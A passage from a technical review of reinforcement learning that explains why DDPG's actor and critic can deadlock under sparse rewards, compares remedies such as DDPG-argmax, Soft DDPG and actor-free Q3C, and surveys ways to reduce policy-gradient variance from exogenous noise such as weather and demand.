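The state is a position s between 0 and 1, and every episode starts at 0. The action a is a move between −0.1 and 0.1, and the next position is s + a, limited to the range 0 to 1. If s + a is below zero, the controller receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. All other rewards are zero, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. From the start, any move to the left earns the reward immediately.

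Matheron and colleagues trained DDPG on this task with 10,000 random seeds. DDPG succeeded in 94% of runs with its usual exploration noise, a random disturbance that changes gradually from step to step. They suspected that the noise caused the failures, because it restarts from zero in each episode and is weakest on the first step, when a move to the left would be rewarded. They replaced it with a simpler rule, under which the controller takes a random action on 10% of steps and otherwise follows the actor. This gives at least a 5% chance of success on the first step of every episode, whatever the actor does. About 1% of runs still failed after 100,000 training steps.

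In every failed run, the actor moved right by the full 0.1 from every position. The random actions still kept reaching the reward. About one in 1,000 stored transitions included a reward, and DDPG trained on 5,000 samples after each failed episode, so each round of training included more than five rewarded samples on average.

Runs succeeded more often when the first reward came early in training. It came within the first 50 steps in 63% of runs, and all of these succeeded. The success rate was 96% when it came later, and 87% when it had not come within the first 1,600 steps.

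### How the actor and critic stop each other

The actor drifts even without a reward, although both networks start with outputs close to zero. Matheron and colleagues tested this by removing the reward from the task and training DDPG on random states and actions. In all ten runs, the actor's output quickly moved to one of its limits, 0.1 or −0.1, in every state. This took about as many steps as the early period in which finding the reward matters most. The drift happens because an untrained critic's value estimates vary slightly between actions, and the actor moves towards the higher estimates. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as the widely used Adam, can make this movement fast even when the differences are tiny.

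**The critic learns the value of the bad policy.** Suppose the actor has drifted to the right. The value of an action is then the return from taking it once and moving right ever after:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s+a<0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At position 0.15, for example, a move of −0.1 leads to 0.05, and a second such move would earn the reward. With γ = 0.99, the first move has a value of 0.99 if the controller then makes the second. But DDPG's target uses the actor's next action, which is a move to the right, so the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0. DQN's target uses the best next action and would be 0.99. With DDPG, the reward therefore affects the estimated value of only the last move, whereas on the plain chain it slowly affected the values of earlier moves too.

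At any given position, the value is 1 for actions that earn the reward immediately and 0 for all others. The actor's update depends only on the slope of the value at the actor's own action, 0.1. The value is flat there, so the gradient is zero and the actor doesn't change. The critic's targets therefore stay fixed too, and the critic already matches them all. Matheron and colleagues prove that neither update changes this actor or critic.

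The proof holds for any batch of transitions, so better data should not help. In a test of this, the optimal policy chose every action after 20,000 steps, and the stuck runs stayed stuck. DDPG's actor update uses only the state from a stored transition, not the recorded action or reward. More successful moves from position 0 only teach the critic that such moves are worth 1, which it has already learned.

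The same problem can arise in any deterministic task where rewards come only at the end of an episode and take finitely many values. If a reward r comes N steps after an action, that action is worth γᴺr. Because N is a whole number, this value stays flat as the action changes, except where it jumps. This happens even with a good policy. If the controller always moves left by 0.1 after its first action, the possible first actions at position 0.15 are worth 0.990, 0.980 or 0.970.

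Matheron and colleagues attribute the deadlock to the critic learning faster than the actor. If the actor always found the action with the highest critic value, DDPG would behave like Q-learning. TD3 uses the same form of actor and critic updates, so the researchers expect it to fail in the same way. TD3 also updates its actor less often than its critic, which may make the deadlock more likely.

### Why most runs escape

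The actor drifts to the right in about half of all runs, but only about 1% fail. Most runs that drift right recover because the neural network cannot represent a sudden jump exactly and usually joins the two levels with a slope. If that slope reaches the actor's action, the actor follows it back to the left.

In a failed run that Matheron and colleagues plotted, the critic's value estimates dipped between the actor's action, 0.1, and the rewarded actions. This made 0.1 a local maximum, so the small remaining gradient held the actor there. They say that the failure does not depend on function approximation errors, and their proof supports this for a perfect critic. But in practice, these errors let most actors escape and help determine which ones stay stuck.

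Unlike in the deadly triad and overestimation, the value estimates here are nearly correct for the policy the controller follows, so a check for soft divergence would not detect the problem. *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in a continuous-time control problem where the actor's objective has several local optima. The critic usually came close to the true value, with a mean squared error of about 0.0005, while the actor's error stayed at about 3.25. The actor and critic were extremely close to the correct solution around epoch 55 but later settled much farther away.

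### Telling a stuck actor from a failure to explore

When exploration fails, the agent finds no reward. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) explains that every action then looks equally good to the agent. Its example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an early DQN never scored above zero.

A stuck DDPG agent has rewards in its replay buffer, and its critic gives high estimates to some actions that its actor never chooses. In the toy task, the agent stayed stuck even when given successful runs. An engineer can check for this problem by evaluating the critic on many actions in the same state. If some score much higher than the actor's choice, and trying them confirms that they are better, the problem is in the actor. The check works best in states just before the reward, because the critic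 may never have learned that earlier states can lead to the reward.

An actor at its limit can also cause exploration to fail. Many controllers pass the actor's output through the function tanh to keep actions between −M and M. *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (2019) points out that if a controller adds its exploration noise before this step, tanh can cancel the noise. For example, if the output before tanh is 5, noise of ±1 changes the action by less than 0.1% of M. The random actions in the toy task avoid this problem because they replace the actor's choice.

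Tanh can also slow the actor's learning even when the critic has a useful slope. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) reports a flight-control simulation in which the inputs to tanh reached values between 5 and 10. In that range the derivative of tanh is at most 0.001, so the gradient that reaches the actor's weights shrinks at least a thousandfold. Combining a penalty on abrupt changes between successive actions with a filter that smooths the actions largely prevented this. The stuck actors in the toy task were also at their limit, so saturation may have helped to keep them there.

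### What the task says about delay

The reward in this task is rare but not delayed, because the best policy earns it on the first step. The 50 and 1,600 steps measure the time from the start of training to the first reward, not from an action to its reward, so the experiment does not show that a longer reward delay makes DDPG fail more often.

It does suggest two ways delay could contribute. If a reward requires a longer sequence of correct actions, the controller will probably find it later in training, when the actor has had more time to drift. And if a state lies several steps from the reward, the critic can learn that state's value only through the actor's next actions, which may be bad.

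A late reward need not produce a flat critic, though. The charge for heating a house changes gradually with the water temperature, so a critic can learn a useful slope even if the charge arrives six hours late. A bonus that the utility pays only when the daily bill is below 10 euros is more like the toy task, because small changes in temperature usually don't affect whether it is paid.

External disturbances can smooth out such a threshold. Suppose a random push of up to 0.2 in either direction is added to each move in the toy task. An actor that always moves right by 0.1 would earn the reward on 25% of first steps, and shifting its move 0.01 to the left would raise this to 27.5%. The critic would have a slope to learn, although its data would be noisier. With pushes of at most 0.05, a move of 0.1 to the right would never earn the reward, and the value there would stay flat. The toy task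 has no such disturbances, so it doesn't show how DDPG performs when weather or demand varies randomly.

The problem may also affect tasks with frequent rewards. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used TD3 to move the atoms of a crystal towards a stable arrangement. A reward meant to reduce the number of steps did not do so. The paper partly attributes this to the deadlock, because the value function for this reward is also piecewise constant, but it did not test this explanation in isolation.

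### Letting the actor consider other actions

Matheron and colleagues tested a variant called DDPG-argmax. For each state in a batch, it samples 100 random actions and trains the actor to imitate the one with the highest Q-value. On the toy task, its success rate quickly reached 100%. At position 0, about half of the sampled actions move left, so the method easily finds a rewarded one. Once the actor moves left there, the critic's targets for neighbouring positions become correct too.

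SAC also solved the task quickly. Its actor produces a probability distribution over actions, so both its critic and its actor learn from a range of actions around the preferred one. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues caution in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) that stochastic actors can still get stuck in local optima, where the distribution settles around inferior actions.

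Matheron and colleagues gave two simulated robots threshold rewards to see whether the deadlock matters in larger tasks. Reacher, a robot arm, earned 1 per step when it was close to a fixed target, and HalfCheetah, a running robot, earned 2 per step when its speed exceeded 2. DDPG-argmax outperformed DDPG on both. In another HalfCheetah test, a trained policy controlled one episode in every 20, so that the replay buffer always contained good behaviour. DDPG did much better with this help but still did not solve the task, while DDPG-argmax performed about the same with or without it. Poor data therefore seem to explain part of DDPG's shortfall, and its actor update explains some of the rest.

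Random sampling becomes impractical with many action dimensions. HalfCheetah has six joints. If good actions took up a tenth of the range for each joint, only one random action in a million would be good, and only about one in 10,000 samples of 100 actions would contain a good one. Matheron and colleagues suggest sampling near the actor's choice or reusing actions from the replay buffer.

Another option is to smooth the critic. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, sample actions ã from a normal distribution around the actor's choice, with standard deviation σ. The critic learns from targets that use such samples, and the actor follows

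$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla_\theta \pi(s)\,\big(\tilde a-\pi(s)\big)\,Q(s,\tilde a)\right]$$

This moves the actor towards sampled actions with high values without needing the critic's slope. The choice of σ matters because, for the stuck actor at position 0, σ = 0.1 would put 16% of the samples in the rewarded region, while σ = 0.02 would put only about one in 3.5 million there.

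Na and Lee compared their method, Soft DDPG, with DDPG on seven simulated tasks with rewards changed to discrete levels. Soft DDPG had a higher average score on six, including Ant (272, up from 191) and Walker2d (80, up from 13). On the seventh, Humanoid, it scored 144, compared with 580 for DDPG. Some of the gains are uncertain because each task was run with only five seeds. On HalfCheetah, the gain was 99 points, but the standard deviation between seeds was over 200 for both methods. Soft DDPG also did worse than DDPG on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid with their original rewards, so smoothing can lower scores when the critic already provides a good slope.

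### Finding the reward sooner

If early rewards protect against the deadlock, better exploration should help to prevent it. Futuhi, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *ETGL-DDPG*, cite Matheron and colleagues' timing result as a reason to explore most at the start of training. Their method makes three changes to DDPG:

- When it explores, it searches stored transitions for a sequence of actions that leads to a rarely visited region.
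- It keeps successful episodes in a separate buffer and draws on them more as training continues.
- It replaces one-step targets with returns that run to the end of the episode. For successful episodes, these are Monte Carlo returns and do not depend on the actor's next action.

Futuhi and colleagues tested ETGL-DDPG on three navigation and three robot-arm tasks with rare rewards. It outperformed DDPG, TD3, SAC and DOIE, an algorithm designed for hard exploration problems. In the hardest maze, only ETGL-DDPG and DOIE reached the goal. When the researchers added each change to DDPG separately, the search helped most and was the only change that produced any success in that maze. The longer returns helped in two tasks and hurt in two, which they attribute to high variance.

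These results show that finding and using rare rewards helps DDPG, but they don't show that the method can free an actor that is already stuck. The method still updates the actor using the critic's slope at the actor's own action. It also takes about 1.5 times as long to train as DDPG. Futuhi and colleagues note that the search and the separate buffer would need changes to work in tasks with random outcomes.

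### Several actors, or none

More recent work treats the deadlock as part of a wider problem: an actor that follows the critic's slope can get stuck on any local maximum. Jain and colleagues train several actors and use the proposed action with the highest Q-value. To stop the additional actors from getting stuck in the same place, each one learns from a modified critic:

$$\Psi(s,a) = \max\{\,Q(s,a),\; Q(s,a_{\text{best}})\,\}$$

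where $a_{\text{best}}$ is the best action that the earlier actors have proposed. This raises the value of all worse actions to the same level and so removes the lower peaks. Jain and colleagues prove that the number of local optima never increases from one modified critic to the next.

However, the modified critic is flat wherever it has raised the values, so an actor there would again have a zero gradient. Jain and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate the modified critic, which gives the actor a gradient to follow. The method outperformed random sampling and ordinary groups of actors in tests that included robot-hand tasks and walking robots with restricted actions.

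*Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues, 2025) removes the actor. For each state, its algorithm, Q3C, generates a limited number of actions, called control points, and estimates a value for each. It calculates the value of any other action as a weighted average of these estimates, giving more weight to nearby points. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the highest value is always at a control point. The controller can find the best action by comparing the control points, much as DQN compares the actions on its list.

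Korkmaz and colleagues compared Q3C with TD3 on standard simulated tasks and on versions in which only some regions of the action space had any effect. These restrictions create separate peaks in the critic. The table shows average scores over ten seeds:

| Task | TD3 | Q3C |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard | 3,113 | 3,206 |
| Hopper, restricted | 1,407 | 1,974 |
| HalfCheetah, standard | 9,985 | 9,469 |
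| HalfCheetah, restricted | 2,277 | 4,358 |
| Inverted pendulum, restricted | 783 | 1,000 |
| Ant, standard | 5,168 | 3,698 |

Q3C did better than TD3 on all three restricted tasks, although the Hopper result is uncertain because scores varied by more than 1,100 points between seeds for both methods. On restricted HalfCheetah, an older actor-free method with a simple quadratic critic scored higher still, at 4,867. Q3C did clearly worse than TD3 on the standard version of Ant. Korkmaz and colleagues kept the original reward functions, so the comparison tests whether a controller can escape local optima, not whether it can learn from rare or delayed rewards.

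## Policy-gradient controllers under random demand and disturbances

The original TRPO learns from fresh data and full returns, so it avoids both DQN's inflated targets and the deadlock between DDPG's actor and critic. Its main difficulty is noise, because when a controller faces random weather or demand, most of the return that follows an action may be unrelated to that action.

Suppose two actions differ by 1 in mean return, and exogenous inputs give each action's return a standard deviation of 20. After n trials of each action, the estimated difference has a standard error of 20√(2/n). The controller needs 3,200 trials of each action to reduce this to 0.5, so that the true difference is two standard errors from zero. If recorded weather or demand could explain 95% of the variance, the remaining variance would be 20 instead of 400, and 160 trials of each action would be enough.

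### Why a longer delay brings in more noise

In the house, suppose one setting leads to a charge 0.10 euros lower than another, and unpredictable weather varies each hour's charge independently, with a standard deviation of 0.30 euros. If the charge arrived within the hour, the controller could compare single charges, and 72 trials of each setting would bring the standard error down to half the difference. If the charge arrives six hours late and the controller can't match charges to settings, it has to add up seven hours of charges and needs 504 trials of each setting for the same precision. With a 24-hour delay, it needs 1,800. Real weather persists from hour to hour, which increases the number further. If the weather shifted all 25 charges in a trial by the same amount, the controller would need 45,000 trials of each setting.

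A long delay between action and reward rules out the usual ways of reducing noise in the return, which are to shorten the return or lower the discount factor. The delay itself adds no noise to a full return, which runs to the end of the episode however late the reward arrives. If every step adds independent noise with standard deviation s, an endless discounted return has a standard deviation of s/√(1 − γ²). This is 2.3s at γ = 0.9, 7.1s at 0.99 and 22s at 0.999. A designer who raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to give a late reward more weight therefore needs about ten times as many trials to measure a difference of the same size.

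### What the trust region does not fix

It is easy to assume that TRPO's trust region protects it from noise. The practical update shows otherwise. Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\hat g^{\top}\hat F^{-1}\hat g}}\;\hat F^{-1}\hat g$$

Here ĝ is the estimated policy gradient, and the matrix F̂ measures how strongly a change in the weights changes the policy. The square root scales the step so that it reaches the edge of the trust region. If ĝ doubles, the step stays the same. If ĝ is pure noise, TRPO still proposes a full-length step, in a random direction. A final check can shorten the step, but it corrects for the formula's approximations and uses the same noisy data.

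In a simplified case where all weights affect the policy equally, suppose the noise in the gradient estimate ĝ is ten times as long as the true gradient and at right angles to it. A small step along ĝ then achieves only about a tenth of the improvement that an equally long step along the true gradient would. With 100 times as much data, the noise would be as long as the true gradient, and the step would achieve 71% of that improvement. Lowering the limit δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes each step ten times shorter, which reduces both the harm from a wrong step and the gain from a right one.

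Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, measured how noisy gradient estimates are in practice. They approximated the true gradient with ten million state-action pairs and compared it with estimates from about 2,000 pairs, a common batch size for TRPO and PPO. The estimates matched the true direction poorly, sometimes with zero or negative correlation, and the match worsened on harder tasks and later in training. The agents still improved, so a poor match does not by itself prevent learning. The experiments used standard simulated robots without wind or changing demand, either of which would add noise.

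Ilyas and colleagues also found that the usual baseline, a learned value network, reduced the variance only slightly at this batch size. Yet agents trained without any baseline earned rewards almost ten times worse. Even a slight reduction in variance can evidently matter a good deal over a whole training run.

Queeney and colleagues modify the trust region by adding a term to F̂ that grows with the measured noise of the gradient and shrinks as the batch gets larger, so the policy moves less in directions where the estimate is unreliable. This makes better use of a noisy gradient, but it doesn't identify whether the controller's setting or the frost caused a high heating bill.

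### A baseline that includes the weather

*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) addresses that problem. Its introductory example is a load balancer that sends each arriving job to one of two equally fast servers. The balancer receives the lengths of both queues as input, and its reward falls as the number of waiting jobs rises. The best policy is to choose the shorter queue. But jobs arrive at random times and a few are very large, so the return depends mostly on which jobs arrive next.

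As an invented example, suppose a light stream of jobs and a burst of large ones are equally likely, the controller picks each queue half the time, and the shorter queue is always better by 2. The average return from this state is −31.

| Jobs that follow | Queue chosen | Return | Minus the state's average | Minus the average for these jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light stream | shorter | −10 | +21 | +1 |
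| Light stream | longer | −12 | +19 | −1 |
| Burst | shorter | −50 | −19 | +1 |
| Burst | longer | −52 | −21 | −1 |

With an ordinary baseline, a policy gradient discourages the right choice when a burst of jobs arrives and encourages the wrong one when few arrive. These errors cancel only over many episodes. A baseline that accounts for the jobs that actually arrived gives each update the right sign.

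Mao and colleagues call such a problem an input-driven Markov decision process. It adds a sequence of inputs z to the usual states and actions. The next state depends on the current state, the action and the current input, and the reward may depend on them too. The next input depends only on earlier inputs. The controller may or may not receive the current input, but it never receives future ones in advance. After the episode, the training algorithm has the whole sequence and can use it to calculate the baseline.

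Using the future in this way adds no bias. Let o be what the controller observes and b(o, z) the baseline for that observation and the inputs from then on. Subtracting b from the return changes the expected gradient, for given o and z, by minus

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|o)\;b(o,z) \;=\; b(o,z)\;\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|o) \;=\; b(o,z)\;\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

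The sum is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. The proof weights each action by π(a|o) even though z is given, which is valid only if the future inputs are independent of the action once the observation is fixed. For TRPO, Mao and colleagues show that the baseline shifts the objective by an amount that doesn't depend on the new policy, so the best update stays the same.

They also calculate the benefit for a walker on a line. At each step the walker chooses to move by +1 or −1, a random push adds another +1 or −1, and the reward is the distance moved forward. For a policy that still chooses at random, the baseline lowers the variance of the gradient by

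$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathrm{Var}(z)}{4\,(1-\gamma^2)^2}$$

This is about 7 at γ = 0.9 and about 631 at γ = 0.99, because outside noise builds up quickly when distant rewards count. At γ = 0.99, the baseline still only lowers the total variance from about 1,250 to 619, since the rest comes from the walker's own random choices. If the pushes were ten times as large, the baseline would reduce the variance about 100-fold. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also treats a controller's own later actions as luck when assigning credit to the current action. A baseline based on the weather does not remove that part of the luck.

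### Learning the baseline from repeated traces

The baseline is hard to learn because it has to predict a return from a long sequence of inputs. Mao and colleagues first tried a recurrent network that processed the sequence, but it did not significantly improve on an ordinary baseline. They then used the fact that a simulator can replay the same inputs many times.

The simpler version fixes ten input sequences and trains a separate value network for each. Because each network trains on only one sequence, it needs only the state as input and learns the state's value under that sequence. All ten networks share one policy. The drawback is that this policy never trains on any other sequence.

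The second version uses meta-learning to find starting weights from which a value network can adapt to any new sequence in a few updates. For each new sequence, the algorithm runs several episodes with the current policy. It adapts the network to the first half of the episodes and uses the result as the baseline for the second half, then swaps the halves and repeats. Otherwise, the network could learn an episode's return, and subtracting the baseline from that same return would hide the effect of the action.

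On the two-server example, an A2C agent with the input-dependent baseline had 50 times less variance in its policy gradient and a 33% higher test reward than an A2C agent with the ordinary baseline. Only the agent with the input-dependent baseline came close to the rule of choosing the shorter queue.

Mao and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019, then tested controllers on five larger tasks, with 100 input sequences held out from training. They had trained the controllers with TRPO on three simulated-robot tasks and with A2C on two computer-systems problems.

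| Task | Random input | Algorithm | Gain over ordinary baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | wind | TRPO | 25% to threefold across the three robots |
| HalfCheetah on floating tiles | buoyancy of the tiles | TRPO | same range |
| Seven-joint arm | position of a moving target | TRPO | same range |
| Load balancing over ten servers | job arrivals and sizes | A2C | 25% to 33% across the two tasks |
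| Choosing video quality | network bandwidth | A2C | same range |

A2C was unstable with its ordinary baseline and did worse than the standard hand-written rule on both computer-systems tasks, but it beat that rule with the input-dependent baseline. The meta-learned version eventually did better than the ten separate networks, which is consistent with ten sequences being too few to represent the wind or the workload.

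Mao and colleagues used full returns in the TRPO tests. They report that generalised advantage estimation changed performance by no more than about 5% for λ between 0.95 and 1. Slightly reducing the weight of distant rewards evidently did not make up for a lack of information about the wind.

PPO also improved with the new baseline, by between 42% and 3.5 times, and its best scores were higher than TRPO's. Mao and colleagues credit this to PPO's clipping, which they say helps when rewards vary a lot. Li and colleagues blamed the same clipping for PPO's failures on the noisy Fork task. Neither group supports its explanation with an experiment that removes only the clipping.

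Rewards arrive promptly in all five tasks, although actions can have lasting effects, as when a large job blocks a queue. The experiments show that exogenous noise can keep TRPO and A2C from finding a good policy and that the baseline helps. The arithmetic implies that the problem grows with the reward delay, but Mao and colleagues did not vary the delay to test this.

### When the inputs are not independent or not replayable

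The proof fails if the inputs respond to the controller. Suppose the occupants open a window whenever the rooms get too hot, and the designer includes window openings among the inputs. A setting of 55 degrees leads to an open window and a high bill. Because the baseline takes the open window into account, it predicts the high bill. The difference between return and baseline is then near zero, so the controller never learns that the setting caused the high bill. Customers who leave a slow web service create the same problem for a load balancer.

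Even in a task with exogenous inputs, it is easy to treat a variable as exogenous when it isn't. In the elevator task of *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026), passengers arrive regardless of what the controller does, but the length of the queue also depends on which passengers the controller has picked up. A baseline may therefore use future arrivals but not future queue lengths.

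The baseline also depends on recordings of the disturbances. Unmeasured wind still adds noise unless the designer can replay it, as a simulator does when it restarts from the same random seed. Replay is a stricter requirement than recording, since a designer can run a simulated house through the same January weather many times but cannot repeat that weather for a real house. Mao and colleagues suggest repeatedly applying recorded forces to a physical robot, and leave the case where inputs cannot be repeated to future work.

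*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) gives a separate reason for caution. It examines baselines that depend on the current action as well as the state, with a correction added to keep the gradient unbiased. Several earlier papers had reported large gains from such baselines. Tucker and colleagues split the variance of the gradient into parts due to the choice of state, the choice of action, and everything that happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the part due to the choice of action. With full returns on a simulated humanoid, the part due to what happens afterwards was so much larger that even a perfect action-dependent baseline would hardly have helped.

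They then looked through the published code to find the source of the gains. One method, Q-Prop, rescaled part of its gradient but not the correction term, which introduced a bias. With both rescaled, it did no better than TRPO. Another paper had reported variance reductions of up to a million times, but its value network was poorly trained, and an ordinary state-dependent baseline achieved a similar reduction. That paper's method also used its baseline on the same data it was fitted to.

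This doesn't refute Mao and colleagues, whose baseline targets the third part of the variance and whose training procedure avoids reusing data in this way. But it does make a higher return weak evidence that a baseline works for the stated reason. The measured 50-fold difference in gradient variance is better evidence, though it comes from the simplest example. Tucker and colleagues also found that a simpler change, making the value network account for the time left in the episode, was enough to improve TRPO consistently.

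The baseline with the lowest variance is not always the best one to use. Mao and colleagues derive this baseline, but in practice they use the expected return for the given inputs because it is easier to estimate. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) shows that a variance-minimising baseline can make learning slower and less stable than a value baseline with the same information.

### Working out afterwards what was luck

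*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that does not require the designer to specify which inputs are exogenous. After each episode, a network summarises the whole record as Φ, and the baseline predicts the return from the state and Φ. A second network predicts the action from the same information, and training penalises Φ for improving that prediction, so what remains in Φ should be information about luck.

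Mesnard and colleagues tested this on a one-step task in which the agent sees a number between −10 and 10 and should answer with the same number. The reward falls with the square of the error, and random noise is added to it. The agent then receives feedback that mixes the number, its answer and the noise. As the noise increased, an ordinary policy gradient did much worse, while the new method was largely unaffected. Performance collapsed when they weakened the penalty that keeps the action out of Φ, because the baseline then subtracted the action's effect on the reward. The method also did somewhat worse than usual with very little noise, since even a little information about the action in Φ made it attribute the action's effect to noise.

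Their most relevant test for delayed rewards is a game with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, collects ten apples in the second, and earns 1 for opening a door in the third if it has the key. In the noisy version, the apples in an episode are either all worth 1 or all worth 10. If both are equally likely, the returns of an agent that collects every apple have a standard deviation of 45, and by the arithmetic at the start of this section, measuring the value of the key would take 16,200 trials of each choice. A standard actor-critic agent needed about three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, while the new method learned to do so quickly and reliably. Both solved the task when every apple was worth 1, so in this case the apples' random value caused the standard agent's slow learning.

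### Planning with the recorded inputs

If the designer knows how the system works and lacks only a forecast of its inputs, a recording of past inputs is useful for more than computing a baseline. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) studies such problems, including the placement of virtual machines on servers in a data centre, where the designer knows the exact rules for filling a server but not what requests will arrive.

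The method uses an optimisation program to calculate the best total reward achievable from each state if the whole recorded sequence of requests were known in advance. It scores each possible action by adding the immediate reward to the best total achievable afterwards. A neural network is then trained to favour actions that score well on average over many recordings. The controller needs no random exploration, because the algorithm can calculate what each untried action would have led to.

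A controller that learns from a planner with knowledge of the future can pick up hindsight bias. Suppose the house can buy a day's heat at a fixed price of 3 euros, or choose a tariff that costs nothing if the controller guesses correctly whether the night will be cold and 10 euros if it guesses wrong. Without a forecast, the guess is right half the time, so the tariff costs 5 euros on average. A planner that knows the night's weather always guesses correctly and puts the tariff's cost at zero, so the controller learns to choose the tariff over the cheaper fixed price. The bias does no harm if it raises the value of all actions equally. Sinclair and colleagues prove that it stays small for several resource problems, but that for some others the loss grows in proportion to the length of the episode.

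The data-centre test used 80 servers and one-day sequences of real requests, and measured how many active servers each method saved compared with Best Fit, a widely used placement rule.

| Method | Servers saved |
|---|---|
| Double DQN | −0.64 |
| PPO | −0.50 |
| Policy gradient with the baseline of Mao and colleagues | −0.06 |
| Hindsight learning, value network | 3.71 |
| Hindsight learning, policy network | 4.33 |
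| Upper bound with full knowledge of requests | 4.96 |

The input-dependent baseline did better than the other standard methods here but did not beat the simple rule. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that it doesn't reduce variance enough for the controller to learn from a practical amount of data. The comparison favours hindsight learning, which uses an optimisation program and exact knowledge of the system, while the baseline needs neither. On real recordings from five server clusters, hindsight learning saved between 0.02 and 3.20 servers on average, and the improvement was statistically significant in three of the five.

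Known dynamics allow other shortcuts. For inventory control, Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023), in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*, improve the policy by gradient descent on its performance, without repeatedly trying random actions in the environment. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* uses each observed input to update the values of many states, including states the controller has never visited. On the elevator task, its algorithm found the best strategy almost immediately, while a standard method got stuck on a worse one. Other methods keep the learning algorithm unchanged and subtract the exogenous part from the reward.

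### Comparing actions under the same luck

Hindsight learning also benefits from comparing actions under identical conditions. Sinclair and colleagues illustrate this with a boat that must choose a route before it knows the wind:

| Wind | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| East (49%) | 100 | 1 |
| West (51%) | 50 | 51 |

They argue that the durations of two routes usually rise and fall together, so comparing them under the same wind needs fewer samples. In their own table, however, the durations move in opposite directions. The difference between the routes under the same wind has a variance of about 2,500, twice the variance of the difference between two trips under independent winds. Hindsight supplies both durations for every recorded wind, but this only offsets the larger variance, so after the same number of recorded trips it is exactly as accurate as sailing each route half the time.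 Comparing actions under the same conditions helps when those conditions affect all actions similarly, as a cold night raises the heating bill for every setting.

Two papers from 2026 work out when exposing several attempts to the same random faults helps a policy gradient. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, studies training in which attempts at the same task share these faults. He defines the "luck share" as the fraction of the reward's variance that the faults explain. Sharing the faults removes that part of the variance from a comparison between two attempts. At a luck share of 95%, independent attempts would need 20 times as many comparisons for the same precision, or 3,200 instead of 160.

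A more precise comparison between attempts doesn't guarantee a less noisy gradient. In Sakib's counterexample, each of eight attempts takes either a right or a wrong action, and a faulty grader sometimes marks successes as failures. Applying the same grader faults to all eight attempts lowers the variance of the comparisons by 9% but more than doubles the variance of the gradient, because one fault can remove the signal from every attempt. Sharing random conditions across attempts also means that a batch of the same size covers fewer conditions.

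Sakib then trained a small language model to use office software whose tools failed at random. Sharing the failures reduced the gradient's variance by 40% to 63% in the training snapshots he measured. The final success rate was 5.1 percentage points higher on average over three runs, but the learning curves did not improve by as much as the criterion he had set in advance required. When he replaced the tool failures with random grading errors, sharing them reduced the variance by 21% to 30% and hardly changed learning.

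Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, extend the idea to environments that nobody can replay. They train a model to predict the next observation from the current one, the action and some random numbers. For a real transition, they infer the random numbers that would have produced it, then run the model with those numbers and a different action. Averaging the predicted returns of several alternatives gives a baseline that shares the luck of the real episode. The baseline adds no bias if the model is exact; otherwise, the bias depends on the model's error. They prove that, with one real episode and three alternatives, the method has less variance than using independent alternatives if the standard deviation due to luck alone is at least 3.8 times the variation in how luck changes the effect of the actions.

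The test used the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, in which a runner must jump over or duck under obstacles that appear at random whatever the player does. Agents trained with alternatives from the new model hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for agents whose alternatives came from an ordinary predictive model with newly sampled randomness. The standard deviation across the 15 training runs was also lower, at about 1 percentage point instead of 14.

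## Removing the part of the reward the controller cannot influence

Input-dependent baselines work only with policy-gradient methods. With DQN or DDPG, the designer can remove the outside influence from the reward before the learning algorithm uses it. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for a mobile phone network.

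In their example, the controller sets the signal strength at which a phone may switch to a stronger frequency band. It receives a penalty for users with low bandwidth. The setting affects how many users have low bandwidth, but so do the number, location and behaviour of the customers, which change with news, special events and traffic accidents. A good setting can therefore earn a low reward in a busy hour. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023), which Trimponias and Dietterich revised in January 2026, uses the same example and extends the method.

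### Splitting the state and the reward

The method first splits the state into exogenous variables x, such as customer demand, and endogenous variables e, which the controller can affect. The variables x are exogenous if their next values depend only on their own current values:

$$P(e',x'\mid e,x,a) = P(x'\mid x)\;P(e'\mid e,x,a)$$

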